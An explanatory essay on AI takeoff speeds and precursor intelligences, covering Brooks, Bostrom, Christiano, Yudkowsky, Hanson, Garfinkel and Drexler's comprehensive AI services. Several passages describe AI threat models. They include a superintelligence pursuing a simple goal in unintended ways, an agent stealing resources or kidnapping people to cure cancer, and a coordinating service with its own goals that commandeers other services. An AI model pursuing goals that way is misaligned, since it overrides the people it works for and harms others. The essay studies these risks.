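# Whether human-level AI arrives into a world that already has narrow superhuman systems, augmented humans and collectively intelligent organisations

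## The question and the ideas it rests on

Human-level AI, also called artificial general intelligence or AGI, is an AI system that can do nearly all the cognitive work a skilled person can do. Most forecasts are about when it will arrive. A separate question is what else will exist by then. There may already be machines that outperform everyone at single tasks, people whose tools or biology have made them more capable, and organisations more intelligent than any of their members. These may change what happens after human-level AI arrives.

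The roboticist Rodney Brooks, who once ran MIT's computer science and AI laboratory, thought that many forecasters had skipped this question. In an essay on seven mistakes in predicting the future of AI, Brooks (2017) called the sixth "Hollywood scenarios". Film plots tend to take the present world and add one new thing. In *Bicentennial Man*, a walking, talking robot serves breakfast to a man reading a printed newspaper, and in *Blade Runner*, the detective uses a coin-operated pay phone to call an android who could pass for human. Adding one thing makes sense for aliens, who would arrive all at once, but a new technology develops alongside many others.

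Brooks saw the same lapse in researchers who fear a hostile or misaligned superintelligence. He argued that by the time anyone can build one, the world will be "populated by many other intelligences" and people will have plenty of experience with them. He expected the early machines to be merely annoying, and later ones to be grumpy and then more intelligent and belligerent, before any machine wanted to be rid of humanity. People would adjust both the machines and their surroundings along the way.

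Brooks was not predicting any of this soon. He thought AGI was possible in principle but much further off than most pundits supposed, and he remarked that no program in 2017 understood a page of code as well as a student one month into a first programming course. Some of the expected precursors now exist, so part of the question can be studied by observation. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues, 2026) records that OpenAI described a coding model it released in February 2026 as "instrumental in creating itself". How such systems affect the last stretch before superintelligence, and human control during it, is still partly a matter of argument.

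### The terms

Definitions of human-level AI differ, and the choice can move a forecast by decades. Sarma and colleagues at the RAND Corporation mean systems that can do most economically valuable work at or above human level. Other researchers require a system to match the best experts at virtually every cognitive task, or to form and pursue its own goals. In a 2023 survey of AI researchers that the RAND team cites, the median date for "high-level machine intelligence" was 2047, while the median for the full automation of labour was 2116. An everyday example of human-level AI is a system that could replace a bookkeeper who works from home. It would have to do the sums and also handle an awkward call to a client or a new tax rule that nobody has explained yet.

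A narrow superhuman system beats the best humans at one task or a few related tasks but cannot do most others. The chess program on a phone is a familiar example. Brooks pointed out that such a victory is little evidence of wider ability, because a good human player can cope with a small change in the rules, while neither Deep Blue, which beat Garry Kasparov at chess in 1997, nor the Go program AlphaGo could.

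An augmented human is a person whose abilities have been raised by a tool or a biological change. Tool augmentation relies on something outside the body, such as the satellite navigation a driver uses to cross an unfamiliar city. Biological augmentation changes the body or the genome. Drinking coffee is a mild example, and selecting embryos for intelligence would be a strong one. Collective intelligence is the ability of a group, together with its rules and tools, to solve problems that its members could not solve alone. For example, an aircraft maker can build an airliner even though no single employee knows how to.

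Takeoff is the period in which AI goes from roughly human level to far beyond it. If an AI system replaced a bookkeeper one spring and could outperform every finance ministry in the world by the next, takeoff would have lasted a year. If the same change took thirty years, a child born at the start could grow up and take AI into account when choosing a trade.

### Partnership before replacement

The idea that people and machines working together would, for a time, outperform either alone is nearly as old as AI research. In *Man-Computer Symbiosis*, the psychologist J. C. R. Licklider (1960) was willing to concede that machines would eventually dominate thinking. He noted that programs already rivalled people "in restricted areas", and that one proved theorems in plane geometry about as fast as Brooklyn high school students and made similar mistakes. But he expected a "fairly long interim"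 in which the main intellectual advances would come from people and computers working closely together.

Licklider estimated how long the interim would last. An Air Force study group had estimated that machines alone would not do much thinking of military significance before 1980. That left five years to develop the partnership between people and computers and fifteen to use it, though he added that the fifteen "may be 10 or 500". People would set the goals, frame the hypotheses and judge the results, and computers would do the routine work in between. His evidence was a record of his own working hours in 1957, which showed that about 85 per cent of his "thinking" time went on getting into a position to think. He once spent several hours on calculations to make six experiments comparable, and then saw what he needed in seconds. He admitted that one man's record is thin evidence, but it shows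 that the interim lasts for as long as machines can do the preparation and people are still needed for the judgement.

Douglas Engelbart (1962), in *Augmenting Human Intellect*, turned the partnership into a research programme at the Stanford Research Institute. The abridged version, *A Conceptual Framework for the Augmentation of Man's Intellect* (Engelbart, 1963), defines augmentation as an increase in a person's capability to approach a complex problem, understand it well enough for the purpose at hand, and find solutions. Engelbart began with how people reach their present effectiveness. They take in information through limited senses and act through limited motor channels, so studying what happens in between should show where technology could help. Licklider had described a stage on the way to thinking machines, whereas Engelbart's aim was to make people more capable. He also had groups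 in mind. According to *Historic Firsts*, a page on the website devoted to his work, the technology that made him famous served a larger vision of augmenting people's collective abilities.

The statistician Irving John Good is better known for the opposite emphasis. Good (1964), in *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine*, defined an ultraintelligent machine as one that far surpasses any person, however clever, at every intellectual activity. Since designing machines is one of those activities, such a machine could design better ones, which could do the same in turn, and this "intelligence explosion" would leave human intelligence far behind. Good also thought that if engineers could build a machine of ordinary human ability, they could probably build an ultraintelligent one at double the cost.

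People who quote that argument often omit a passage a few paragraphs later, where Good wrote that until the machine existed, people and computers in very close partnership would perhaps perform the best intellectual feats. The computer would supply speed and accuracy, and the person imagination. An ultraintelligent machine would be expensive, and sponsors might refuse to pay even a small fraction of its worth until somebody had built one. Impressive feats by human-machine teams, by 1980 or so, would persuade them to pay, so in Good's account the partnership helps fund the explosion rather than delaying it.

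Thirty years later the mathematician and science-fiction writer Vernor Vinge (1993), in *The Coming Technological Singularity*, listed four ways greater-than-human intelligence might arise. Computers might become superhumanly intelligent, or large networks might "wake up" together with their users. People might become so closely linked to computers that they count as superhumanly intelligent. Biologists might improve the human brain itself. Vinge called the work on networks and interfaces intelligence amplification and thought it very likely "a much easier road" than pure AI, because the hardest problems are already solved in humans. He guessed that a person with a doctorate and a good workstation could already get top marks on any written intelligence test.

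Several of his proposals were modest enough to try at once. He wanted chess tournaments to admit teams of a human and a computer, hoping this would advance work on amplifying human intelligence as computer entrants had advanced AI. He also wanted software that would make a committee more effective than its members. He thought the internet was progressing fastest and might bring about the Singularity, his name for the arrival of superhuman intelligence, before anything else did.

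### Bostrom's forms and paths

The philosopher Nick Bostrom gave these possibilities their standard classification in his book *Superintelligence* (2014). He defined superintelligence as an intellect that greatly exceeds human performance in virtually every domain of interest. Katja Grace, who led an online reading group on the book, lists his five routes to superintelligence in *Superintelligence Reading Group 3*: AI, whole brain emulation (a scanned brain that runs as software), biological enhancement, brain-computer interfaces, and networks and organisations.

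Bostrom distinguished three forms of superintelligence. A speed superintelligence does what a human mind does, but much faster. His example is an emulated brain that runs at ten thousand times normal speed, reads a book in a few seconds and writes a doctoral thesis in an afternoon. A collective superintelligence consists of many smaller intellects and improves when it gains members or organises them better. A quality superintelligence can do intellectual work that humans in practice cannot, much as humans can do intellectual work that other animals cannot. Vinge had earlier drawn a similar line between "weak" superhumanity, a human-like mind at high speed, and "strong" superhumanity. He asked whether a thousand years of a dog's thinking would add up to a human insight.

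Which form a system takes affects what it is good for. In *Superintelligence 5*, Grace gives the example of searching for a fact on the internet. A person running at ten times normal speed would find it in a tenth of the time, but ten ordinary people searching in parallel would find it only a little sooner than one. She also remarks on how slowly companies and governments move. An employee of a large store can react at once when someone steals chewing gum, but the organisation as a whole may have taken months or years to design the procedures that put the employee there. Bostrom did not count present-day firms as superintelligent. *Are corporations superintelligent*, from AISafety.info, explains that he reserved the term "collective superintelligence" for hypothetical systems much more powerful than any existing human group.

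He held, though, that each form could eventually produce the others. A collective superintelligence might be poor at a problem that is hard to divide into parts and still be able to build a machine that solves it. Better organisations may therefore reach superintelligence by building AI, so the two need not be competing routes.

Of the ways to make people smarter, Bostrom thought genetics looked more promising than nutrition or drugs. Better nutrition brings modest gains, mainly to badly nourished people, and he doubted that any drug could dramatically raise a healthy person's intelligence. One genetic technique, iterated embryo selection, would fit many rounds of selection into a single human generation. *SRG 4*, another of Grace's guides, gives Bostrom's view that genetic methods might produce a population whose average member is smarter than anyone who has ever lived. Even so, the route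 is slow, because a selected embryo needs about two decades to become a researcher.

He thought brain-computer interfaces were unlikely to lead to superintelligence because surgery carries health risks, eyes and ears are already hard to improve on as channels into the brain, and the bottleneck probably lies elsewhere in the brain. One person also couldn't simply download another's knowledge, because each brain stores concepts in its own way. Networks and organisations can improve through better communication, incentives and ways of pooling information, and were already doing so gradually.

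Bostrom expected less warning on the AI route, because attempts to build general intelligence might fail almost completely until researchers supplied the last missing component. He therefore allowed that AI might arrive suddenly, even though he accepted that progress in biology and organisations would be gradual.

### Existing and mattering

People who discuss precursors often conflate two claims, but evidence for the first is not by itself evidence for the second. The first, the existence claim, is that narrow superhuman systems, augmented humans and collectively intelligent organisations will exist before human-level AI. The second, the importance claim, is that they will change the outcome, by slowing or speeding takeoff or by helping people keep control.

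Brooks argues briefly that nobody will be caught unawares because there will be many lesser intelligences first. This follows only if the lesser machines have spread widely enough for people to learn from them, and if the lessons carry over to stronger machines. The first condition looks doubtful given the seventh mistake on Brooks's own list, where he insists that new technology spreads far more slowly than researchers imagine. Factories still run on controllers that date from 1968 and imitate electrical relays, and one large manufacturer told him that it aimed for three software upgrades every twenty years. If adoption is that slow, laboratories could go through several generations of AI before most people have used one.

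Sarma and colleagues distinguish between when a capability first exists, usually inside the company that developed it, when it is widely deployed, and when it measurably changes society. Brooks's argument holds only if weaker AI has changed society before much stronger AI exists in any laboratory. The historical evidence on the length of these gaps is mixed. Productivity gains from electricity in American manufacturing came two to four decades after factories first adopted it, whereas ChatGPT had 100 million users within two months. But the number of users measures deployment and is weak evidence of how far institutions have adapted.

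Someone can accept the existence claim without accepting much of the importance claim, as Vinge did. He expected automation to spread to increasingly high-level jobs for years before the decisive event, but he still thought the event would probably come as a surprise, perhaps even to the researchers who set it off.

Those who do think precursors matter disagree about the direction of the effect. Paul Christiano, an AI researcher, expects weaker AI to transform the economy first, which would make takeoff more gradual. In Good's account, human-machine teams bring the ultraintelligent machine nearer by attracting money. Bostrom described a system that is below human level in most respects but very good at coding and AI research, and that improves itself until it is superintelligent. Such a precursor would trigger a fast takeoff.

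Control is a separate question. Vinge had hoped that amplification would be safer, since it lets people take part in what comes next, but he gave up that hope while writing. Amplified individuals could form a "sinister elite", and would have an evolved tendency towards deadly competition that a machine built from scratch might lack. Readers of *SRG 4* argued over the same point in the discussion beneath it. One proposed that organisations of people equipped with steadily improving weak AI could keep AI development under control. Another replied that most of the superintelligence would then come from the AI rather than the people. The first answered that AI alone would have serious gaps that its human partners could fill, but this is a reason for confidence only as long as those gaps remain.

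## The view that weaker AI transforms the world first

Brooks expected people to have plenty of experience with lesser machine intelligences before anyone built a dangerous one, but said little about why the lesser machines would change much. Paul Christiano offered an economic reason. In *Takeoff speeds* (2018) he argued that the dispute over takeoff is mostly about the period before powerful AGI exists. He thought weaker AI would have "radically transformed the world" by the time AGI arrived, so any plan for AGI would have to work while "everything is already going crazy". His opponents, as he understood them, pictured a world much like that of 2018, except that somebody was about to gain a decisive strategic advantage, a lead large enough to dominate everyone else.

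### From slightly worse AI to a changed world

Christiano expected people to see AGI coming and "invest heavily" in it, so many groups would be trying to make AI as useful as they could. He reasoned that one of them would build a worse version of any given system first, because a worse version is easier to build. He also thought an AI slightly less capable than an "incredibly intelligent" one would bring growth almost as fast and military capabilities almost as great. If so, the world would already have changed radically by the time the better system appeared.

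The slightly worse AI also has a slightly worse predecessor, and the same reasoning applies to that one. Repeating the reasoning eventually leads back to systems that only save a firm some money, and the world never goes from ordinary to unrecognisable in one step.

Christiano also made the argument in terms of investment. The passage is preserved in Yudkowsky and Christiano (2021), a transcript of comments on the essay by Eliezer Yudkowsky, the best-known defender of fast takeoff. Suppose a project can raise $10 billion to train an AI that could take over the world. Christiano argued that six months earlier, it would almost certainly have been worthwhile for someone to raise half that sum and train an AI that could merely transform the world, because they would have earned six months of "absurd profits". A sudden leap would mean that every investor had missed this chance. This is a good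 reason to doubt sudden leaps only if investors can tell beforehand what the smaller sum would buy, and they can't if nobody knows which design will work until one does.

Few people would deny that worse versions come first. Yudkowsky objects most strongly to the premise about value, since he sees no reason why a system with 95 per cent of the technology should have even 10 per cent of the impact.

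Christiano considered several other arguments for a jump and answered most of them by pointing to an intermediate AI. He argued that AI that is mediocre at improving itself will come before AI that is great at it. He also argued that, although current AI is slow to deploy and powerful AI will be fast, some AI in between will take an intermediate time. He treated the idea of a "secret sauce", a single missing insight that makes intelligence work, as a claim about history. He replied that such cases seem uncommon and that past AI applications had depended relatively little on key insights.

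Another argument is that there is a universality threshold, beyond which a system can learn anything given enough time. Christiano replied that if universality is so useful, designers will accept slower or more expensive systems to get it early, so the first universal systems will be weak. He said he did not understand a further argument, that understanding tends to "click" all at once, and was unsure whether it had any merit.

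These replies give an order of events but not the length of each stage. If an AI that is mediocre at improving itself arrives only a week before one that is great at it, nobody has time to adapt. Christiano thought the gap between very powerful and incredibly powerful AI was likely to be years, largely because of the record of other technologies, though he considered nuclear weapons the biggest exception.

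*Likelihood of discontinuous progress around the development of AGI*, by the AI forecasting research group AI Impacts, gives this view some support. The group measures a jump by how many years of progress at the earlier rate would have produced the same gain. It describes the base rate of large jumps across all technologies as extremely low and finds no convincing argument for expecting a higher rate for AGI, though it regards the question as open. A low base rate is a good reason to hesitate before predicting a jump, but it cannot settle whether intelligence behaves like other technologies, which is what the two sides disagree about.

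One of Christiano's readers suggested that a new algorithm can sometimes put a problem into an easier complexity class, where the work grows far more slowly with the size of the problem, and that the last obstacle to self-improvement might be overcome this way. Christiano knew of no such advance with a significant economic effect. He said that a single example would change his view a little, and that he would probably change it a lot if such advances turned out to be common.

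### The chimpanzee objection

Christiano thought the best argument for fast takeoff came from evolution. Chimpanzee brains are built much like human brains, yet chimpanzees have no science or industry, and humans dominate the planet. If the gap between a slightly worse AGI and AGI were like the gap between a chimpanzee and a person, the weaker system would be of little use, and the world would look ordinary until AGI arrived.

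Christiano answered that evolution selects for individuals' reproductive success in their present surroundings, not for usefulness in this sense. The tasks a chimpanzee faces have little to do with designing tools or accumulating knowledge. Human groups can vastly outcompete chimpanzee groups, but he considered this almost an accidental by-product of advantages to individuals. Evolution also selects for immediate benefits, so it would not equip chimpanzees for science even if science would eventually have helped them. Simple changes might have made chimpanzees much better at technology, but there was no particular reason for natural selection to produce them early.

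A quantity can change abruptly when nobody is optimising it. *Yudkowsky Contra Christiano On AI Takeoff Speeds*, an essay on the blog Astral Codex Ten, compares evolution to a company that keeps improving its products but forgets to set up a sales department. When the chief executive finally opens one, sales go from almost nothing to millions overnight. A normal company would not leave such an easy gain untouched for years. AI developers want useful systems, so they should find the easy gains as they go, and Christiano therefore expected usefulness to rise more steadily. The machine that corresponds to a chimpanzee would "look nothing like an actual chimp", and he thought it would almost certainly have given its owner a decisive strategic advantage in the world of 2018.

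This is a good reason not to treat the human case as a forecast for AI, but it doesn't show that AI progress will be smooth. Yudkowsky replies that the human case still proves that a small change in design can produce very wide ability. Developers can overlook things too, because they optimise for what they can measure or sell. They might overlook Bostrom's last missing component because it brings almost no benefit until it is in place.

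A reader put a harder version of the objection to Christiano. The mathematician John von Neumann had a brain of roughly ordinary size, yet he was far better at technical work than most people, so perhaps small differences in design matter a great deal even within one species. Christiano thought his answer still applied but conceded it was weaker here, because evolution came closer to selecting for technical aptitude in humans than in chimpanzees.

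### Many teams in a changing world

The economist Robin Hanson defended gradual progress ten years before Christiano, in a 2008 debate with Yudkowsky. Hanson expected the AI revolution to resemble the agricultural and industrial ones, and nobody can name the moment when industrialisation happened. *Yudkowsky Contra Christiano On AI Takeoff Speeds* summarises his case as saying that different people invent different things over decades or centuries, and each invention makes others possible, as mechanical gears led to the steam engine and the steam engine to the railway.

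Hanson also held that many teams would share the work and would trade and copy one another's innovations, which would make it hard for one project to get far ahead. Suppose ten teams each find one equally valuable improvement a year. A team that trades with the other nine can use ten improvements, while a team that keeps its discovery secret can use only one and would have to be ten times as inventive to keep up. The advantage of trading disappears if improvements work only in the system they were made for, or if one team's AI begins to produce them faster than all the other teams combined.

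Hanson expected the first human-level machines to be emulations of scanned brains. Machine learning has since advanced much faster than brain scanning, so that expectation looks dated, but the point about trade doesn't depend on it. Christiano thought the case for slow takeoff didn't need many of Hanson's more detailed claims, such as the claim that intelligence is messy and has many parts. He was also asking a somewhat different question, how capability grows over time, whereas Hanson was asking how it is distributed among projects. A gradual takeoff could still happen within a single firm if nobody managed to copy its work, and a sudden discovery could still leak to every laboratory within a week.

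Ben Garfinkel's *How sure are we about this AI stuff?* (2018) describes the usual story about an AI disaster. A single system quickly becomes far more capable than any other system or person, its designers give it a simple goal, and it pursues that goal in a way they never intended. In Garfinkel's example, the owner of a paperclip factory finds a superintelligent AI on the doorstep, with a slot for typing in a goal. The owner, the factory and the rest of the economy have not changed before the AI arrives.

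Garfinkel found it hard to turn such stories into plausible scenarios. He saw no clear reason to expect the jump, and the order of events seemed wrong to him. In machine learning, developers usually start with a goal or a form of feedback, and the system becomes more capable as they train it on that. People therefore see weak versions of the system pursuing the goal before they see strong ones. Most of the writing he criticised also predated the rise of deep learning, the method behind current AI.

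Garfinkel later coined the term "sudden emergence" for the assumption about the jump. Issawiki's *Sudden emergence* defines it as a run of mostly inconsequential systems followed by a leap to extremely capable ones, or a discontinuity "to (rather than from) AGI". *Ben Garfinkel on scrutinising classic AI risk arguments*, an interview by Lempel, Wiblin and Harris (2020), also discusses the "brain in a box", a lone artificial mind in an otherwise familiar world. Christiano rejects a leap to AGI but not a leap from it, as he expects growth to become explosive once AI is powerful enough.

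Garfinkel showed that advocates of sudden emergence had not made their case, but he did not show that progress will be gradual. He referred his audience to Christiano and Katja Grace on the likelihood of jumps, so his doubts are not independent support for theirs. He also gave a reason not to take comfort from gradual change. An Englishman in 1780 who wanted industrialisation to turn out well for people today might have found very little he could do about it, even as it happened around him.

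### The output test

Christiano made his prediction precise in terms of world output, the total value of what the world produces in a year. Takeoff is slow if output doubles over a complete four-year interval before the first one-year interval in which it doubles. An eight-year doubling should likewise come before a two-year one.

At a steady annual growth rate *g*, output doubles in ln 2 / ln(1 + *g*) years. Growth of 3 per cent, roughly the recent rate, gives a doubling time of 0.693 / 0.0296, or about 23 years. Doubling in eight years requires annual growth of about 9 per cent, in four years about 19 per cent, in two years about 41 per cent, and in one year 100 per cent. The test is therefore whether the world economy spends several years growing about six times as fast as it does now before it grows more than thirty times as fast.

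Three imaginary paths show how it works. Each starts with output at 100, and in each the economy doubles during the fifth year.

| Path | Growth in years 1 to 4 | Output after year 4 | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Steady acceleration | 10%, 15%, 25%, 35% | 213 | Slow takeoff |
| Ordinary growth, then a jump | 3%, 3%, 4%, 5% | 116 | Fast takeoff |
| Late acceleration | 3%, 5%, 10%, 30% | 155 | Fast takeoff |

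The four-year interval has to end before the one-year interval begins. Otherwise every path would pass, because output also doubles over any four years that include the one-year doubling. The third path counts as fast takeoff even though output grows at ten times the present rate in its fourth year. A world can therefore fail Christiano's test and still be changing drastically when very powerful AI arrives.

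Christiano's own example was AI that could produce growth of 50 per cent a year, followed some years later by AI that could produce 100 per cent. Two years at 50 per cent multiply output by 2.25, so a two-year gap is enough to pass the test. If the gap were six months and followed a long period of 3 per cent growth, output would rise by only about 36 per cent in the four years before the jump to 100 per cent growth, and the path would fail the test. The result depends almost entirely on the length of the gap, which the argument estimates by analogy with other technologies.

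He meant the threshold for fast takeoff to be quicker than anything in history, though he thought the agricultural revolution would probably look similar if sped up ten thousand times. Daniel Kokotajlo, in a note for AI Impacts, checked whether world output had ever doubled over one period without first doubling over a period four times as long. In one candidate case, output doubled in the 300 years after 1300 and had not doubled in the 1,200 years before. However, it had doubled over the 1,200 years that ended in 1200, and it fell between 1100 and 1300. The growth after 1300 therefore looks more like a recovery, and Kokotajlo did not count it as a true exception.

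In his exchanges with Yudkowsky, Christiano put the chance of fast takeoff, by this test, at about 30 per cent, and the chance of something like Yudkowsky's more extreme scenario at perhaps 10 to 20 per cent.

He chose output as his measure because he thought it was a good indicator of other large effects, including military ones. But output measures what people have produced with a technology, which can lag well behind what the technology can do. World output was still growing at ordinary rates in 2026, but we cannot tell from that alone how capable the best systems are.

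### Why slow does not mean late

In this debate "slow" describes the shape of the change, and the test for it doesn't specify when the first doubling happens. If two people agree on when superintelligence will arrive, the one who expects a slow takeoff expects AI to affect the world more, and sooner, because the upheaval starts years before that date. Christiano put this as "slower takeoff means faster progress". Yudkowsky objects that the two sides need not agree on the date, and that believers in slow takeoff often expect the large effects later than he does. He is right that the slogan holds only if both sides agree on the date.

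It does, however, link a forecast of AGI to a forecast about the economy. Anyone who expects slow takeoff and the first one-year doubling within about five years must also expect the four-year doubling to begin almost immediately.

The term "slow takeoff" has annoyed even people who know its technical meaning. *"Slow" takeoff is a terrible term for "maybe even faster takeoff, actually"* proposes "smooth" and "sharp" instead, because readers will predictably take "slow" to mean that AGI is far off. *Davidson On Takeoff Speeds* compares gradual takeoff to skiing down Mount Everest, where each millimetre of the slope is only a little lower than the last. It reports a model by researcher Tom Davidson in which AI goes from being able to do 20 per cent of human jobs, weighted by economic value, to all of them in about three years, and becomes significantly superhuman within another year. Christiano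 himself expected the transition to take only a few years and warned that people who had not prepared could "easily drop the ball".

### Revenue before takeoff

World output would distinguish the two views only late, since on either view AI has little effect on it until fairly near the end. Christiano later restated the disagreement in terms of the revenue of general AI systems, which would differ earlier. On the slow view, that revenue should reach tens of trillions of dollars a year before growth becomes explosive. On the fast view it should be smaller, and he suggested a range from $10 million, about what ten people in a basement might earn, to $10 trillion. He noted that cost might be a more reliable measure than revenue, which depends on accounting details such as which transactions take place inside a single firm.

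He then treated rising revenue as evidence. The range from $10 million to $10 trillion covers six factors of ten. He guessed that revenue would be about $1 billion in 2023, which is two factors of ten up the range. If fast takeoff is equally likely to begin within any of the six, and has not begun by then, a third of the fast-takeoff possibilities are ruled out. Under slow takeoff, revenue was almost certain to pass this point, so the odds of slow takeoff are multiplied by 1 divided by 2/3, or 1.5. At $100 billion, two-thirds of the possibilities are ruled out and the original odds are multiplied by 3. A 70 per cent belief in slow takeoff would rise to about 78 per cent after the first milestone and 88 per cent after the second.

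The arithmetic depends on the range, and a critic who expected a fast takeoff did not accept that range. In his view the language models earning the money were not early forms of AGI, so his belief about AGI implied nothing about their revenue, just as conservation of energy implies nothing about the half-life of tritium. He added that hardly anyone would have expected revenue to stop short of the first milestone, $1 billion, because translation alone is an industry worth around $60 billion a year and people had known since the 1990s that software could do some of it.

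That second point is strong, because reaching a level that both sides expected should not change anyone's view. Christiano replied that reaching $1 billion was still some evidence of how general the systems were, since it had not been obvious beforehand that imitating human text would produce software that could hold a customer-support conversation or help a programmer. He also offered to extend the range to $100 trillion, which lowers the two factors to about 1.4 and 2.3.

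Christiano conceded less on the first point. He argued that a person may decline to predict the revenue of systems that fall short of AGI, but anyone who predicts a fast takeoff has already predicted that those systems will not transform the world. On that view, their impact must level off somewhere. The critic suggested that it might level off at about the scale of the internet or the car, and Christiano asked what principle would allow $1 trillion a year but rule out $10 trillion. An answer would have to name some ability that AI lacks until AGI arrives and that a large part of the economy cannot do without.

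## The view that general ability is assembled from specialised systems

Christiano had asked what useful ability AI would lack until AGI arrived. In *Reframing Superintelligence*, the engineer Eric Drexler (2019) argued that there need not be any such ability. He described AI as a growing collection of services, each doing one kind of task, such as translating a document or designing an aircraft part. Together the services could eventually do nearly everything people can do, and do it better, although no single system could. Drexler called this comprehensive AI services. In EA Global's *Reframing Superintelligence* (2018), a talk on the same ideas, he explained that "comprehensive" serves the same purpose as "general" in AGI.

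Drexler's collection of services is general because one of the services develops new ones, so the collection can handle unfamiliar requests that a fixed set could not.

### Automating AI development

He starts from the fact that AI development is itself a set of tasks, such as inventing training methods, writing tests, searching for better network designs and watching how finished products behave. If AI can eventually speed up and automate every human task, it can do the same for these, one at a time, and each one it takes over speeds up the rest. Good's intelligence explosion would then take place across an industry, without a machine that rewrites itself. By 2019 researchers already had programs that searched for better network designs and training algorithms, though people still had to define what the programs searched through.

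Drexler needed a further argument to show that services come before general agents, so he considered what a laboratory would do with software that was good at improving AI. The laboratory could build the software into an agent that pursues goals in the world and keeps modifying itself. But well before the software was good enough for that, the laboratory could use it in ordinary development and sell the results. Drexler thought the agent would be strictly harder to build, because it would need all the same functions in one system. He also saw little demand for it, because customers who want a car driven or a theorem proved don't need one system that does both.

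The argument's weak point is its claim that building an agent is an extra, harder step. If training one general system is the cheapest way to get a hundred services, the general system comes first. Drexler also hedged the order, writing that services "will (or readily could)" precede agents. The words in brackets change a forecast into a statement about what developers could do, and the report is partly advice to developers. Drexler expected somebody to build AGI agents eventually unless others actively prevented it, because so many people want to.

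### A drug request

Drexler sketched how services could handle an engineering design, and argued that biomedical research could be divided up in much the same way. Designing a drug involves both engineering and biomedical research. For example, a research team might want a once-daily tablet that blocks a protein involved in a kidney disease.

The team first describes what it wants to a conversational service, which uses a model of human concerns to raise points the team has left out, such as whether pregnant patients will take the drug. Another service turns the description into technical requirements, including how tightly the molecule must bind, how long it must stay in the blood and how much toxicity is acceptable.

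The system then has to find services that can do the work. Drexler suggested representing every task and service as a long list of numbers, its position in a space where similar things lie close together. The system then looks up the services nearest to the task. Online shops already did something similar, and Alibaba used the method to match products with customers on a scale of billions.

One service proposes molecules, others simulate and score them, and the cycle repeats. If no existing service can predict how this kind of molecule behaves in a damaged kidney, the system passes the task to a slower and broader service that trains new predictors. If that fails, the task goes to a still broader service that needs more resources and tries new network designs and training methods. Once a predictor works, it joins the collection, and the next team with a similar problem can use it immediately.

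Competing services look for flaws in the best candidates. Law and medical ethics require people to decide whether to go ahead with animal experiments and clinical trials, and AI tools help them by describing the likely consequences of each proposal. Drexler regarded this oversight as part of the task, not a delay.

Drexler had in mind a warning from writers on AI safety that a superintelligent agent with the goal of curing cancer might steal resources or kidnap people to experiment on. Nothing in the chain of services has the goal of curing cancer. The simulator predicts how a molecule behaves, and the critic finds faults. However, something still has to divide the work, decide which results to trust and notice if the team has picked the wrong protein. That takes a broad understanding of the problem, and Drexler's critics concentrated on this requirement.

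### Whether the work can be divided

The AI researcher Richard Ngo (2019), in *Comments on Comprehensive AI Services*, accepted much of the forecast. He thought services could replace people at most cognitively difficult jobs well before anyone built a single superhuman AGI. For example, a system might learn from court documents to imitate lawyers well enough to replace most of them, without understanding law as they do. But he doubted services would still be competitive at the highest levels of ability. He thought powerful services would be hard to make safe individually, and weak ones would be hard to combine into anything as good as a unified agent.

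His example was the essay he was writing, which required him to keep in mind an overall impression of Drexler's ideas. He had formed that impression through conversations and reading, and he kept revising it as he wrote. He couldn't see how one service could hold the impression while another wrote the sentences.

Drexler argues in his report that a single system still divides labour, but less visibly. Human organisations separate chemistry from finance because the two have little to do with each other day to day, and a machine that did both would have to reproduce that separation internally. He cites a translation system in which a managing component sends fragments of a sentence to a few of several thousand small "expert" networks. The experts developed their specialities during training, without the designers assigning them.

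That example supports Ngo's view at least as much as Drexler's. Ngo argued that the best parts of a general system would not be ones whose roles people had specified or could even understand, because systems that learn their own internal structure were already beating systems with hand-designed structure. The experts in the translation system specialised in what Drexler called peculiar aspects of text. Ngo noted that if parts like these count as services, so do the lobes of the brain, and a collection of such services could be as dangerous as any agent.

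Ngo also expected problems with the service that coordinates the others. To carry out a large project, it would need superhuman planning, wide knowledge and a long time horizon. If it had goals of its own, it could use every other service to pursue them. Ngo guessed that Drexler would divide the coordinator into bounded services too, and that their real disagreement was about how much this would reduce performance. Neither had a measurement of that reduction in 2019.

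### Whether tools remain tools

In a 2016 essay, the writer Gwern Branwen argued that even if developers begin with tools, which only answer questions, competition will push them to build agents, which act. A person has to read a tool's advice and carry it out, so a rival who lets the machine act is faster and pays for less labour. Branwen added that acting makes a system more intelligent, because an agent can choose which data to learn from, which experiments to run and how to use its computing time.

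Drexler's model deals well with the point about learning, because the choice of data and experiments happens during development and the finished product doesn't have to make it. A company can pool millions of miles of driving a day from all its cars to train the next version, and no car could learn as quickly on its own.

He conceded that the need for speed would lead machines to take over decisions in missile defence and financial trading, where a delay can mean losing. He thought strategy was different because good plans take months or years to carry out and quality matters more than speed. An AI system that could make excellent decisions could instead offer excellent options, and a leader could quickly pick one. He also expected senior people to want to keep their authority.

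Ngo questioned whether this would last. Once a chief executive can no longer improve on an AI system's strategy, or on the way another system carries it out, the company has no commercial reason to keep the executive. The separate systems might then merge into one that makes the decisions and has an open-ended goal such as maximising shareholder value. Ngo reports that Drexler agreed this was dangerous and considered it more relevant than other threats. This is a large concession, because Drexler offered a world of services as an alternative to a world of agents, and it means the first can turn into the second.

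### The model after language models

When Drexler published his report, the most capable AI systems were specialised. Large language models soon made the objection about a single general learner much more pressing. Ngo had already pointed out that people use mostly the same mental faculties for most tasks, so if many services needed similar faculties, one system that contained them all would be more efficient. *Updating Drexler's CAIS model*, an essay written more than four years after the report, argues that Drexler had neglected foundation models, which developers train once on very broad data and then adapt to many uses. Its author had taken Drexler to mean that developers would train a separate model from scratch for each task in the economy. One reader went further in the discussion of the essay and saw a trend towards a single huge system that acts as one entity.

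Drexler revisited the report in 2023. He wrote that he had expected specialised systems to provide specialised services, but a single language model could translate, summarise, write code and answer medical questions. This "significantly (but not decisively)" undercut his argument that a general agent would be more complex to build than a collection of services. He now thought that general agents might be easier to develop than he had supposed, and that somebody would probably build them. But he also found support for his original account in the way developers were adapting general models to particular jobs through further training and instructions. He concluded that general ability makes specialisation easier.

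That defence keeps the idea of separate services but weakens the original claim that specialised systems came first. A hospital may use one service to read scans and another to write letters, but if both are versions of one model, the general ability came before the specialisation.

*Orchestrating Intelligence* (2025), an essay by Drexler, gives an economic reason to expect specialists anyway. The cost of training a model is roughly proportional to its number of parameters (its adjustable numbers) multiplied by the amount of training text. Developers get the best results when they increase the text in proportion to the parameters, so cost rises with the square of the number of parameters. The computing budget for one model of 500 billion parameters would therefore pay for 100 models of 50 billion or 10,000 models of 5 billion. Together, the 100 models have 5 trillion parameters, ten times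 as many as the large one.

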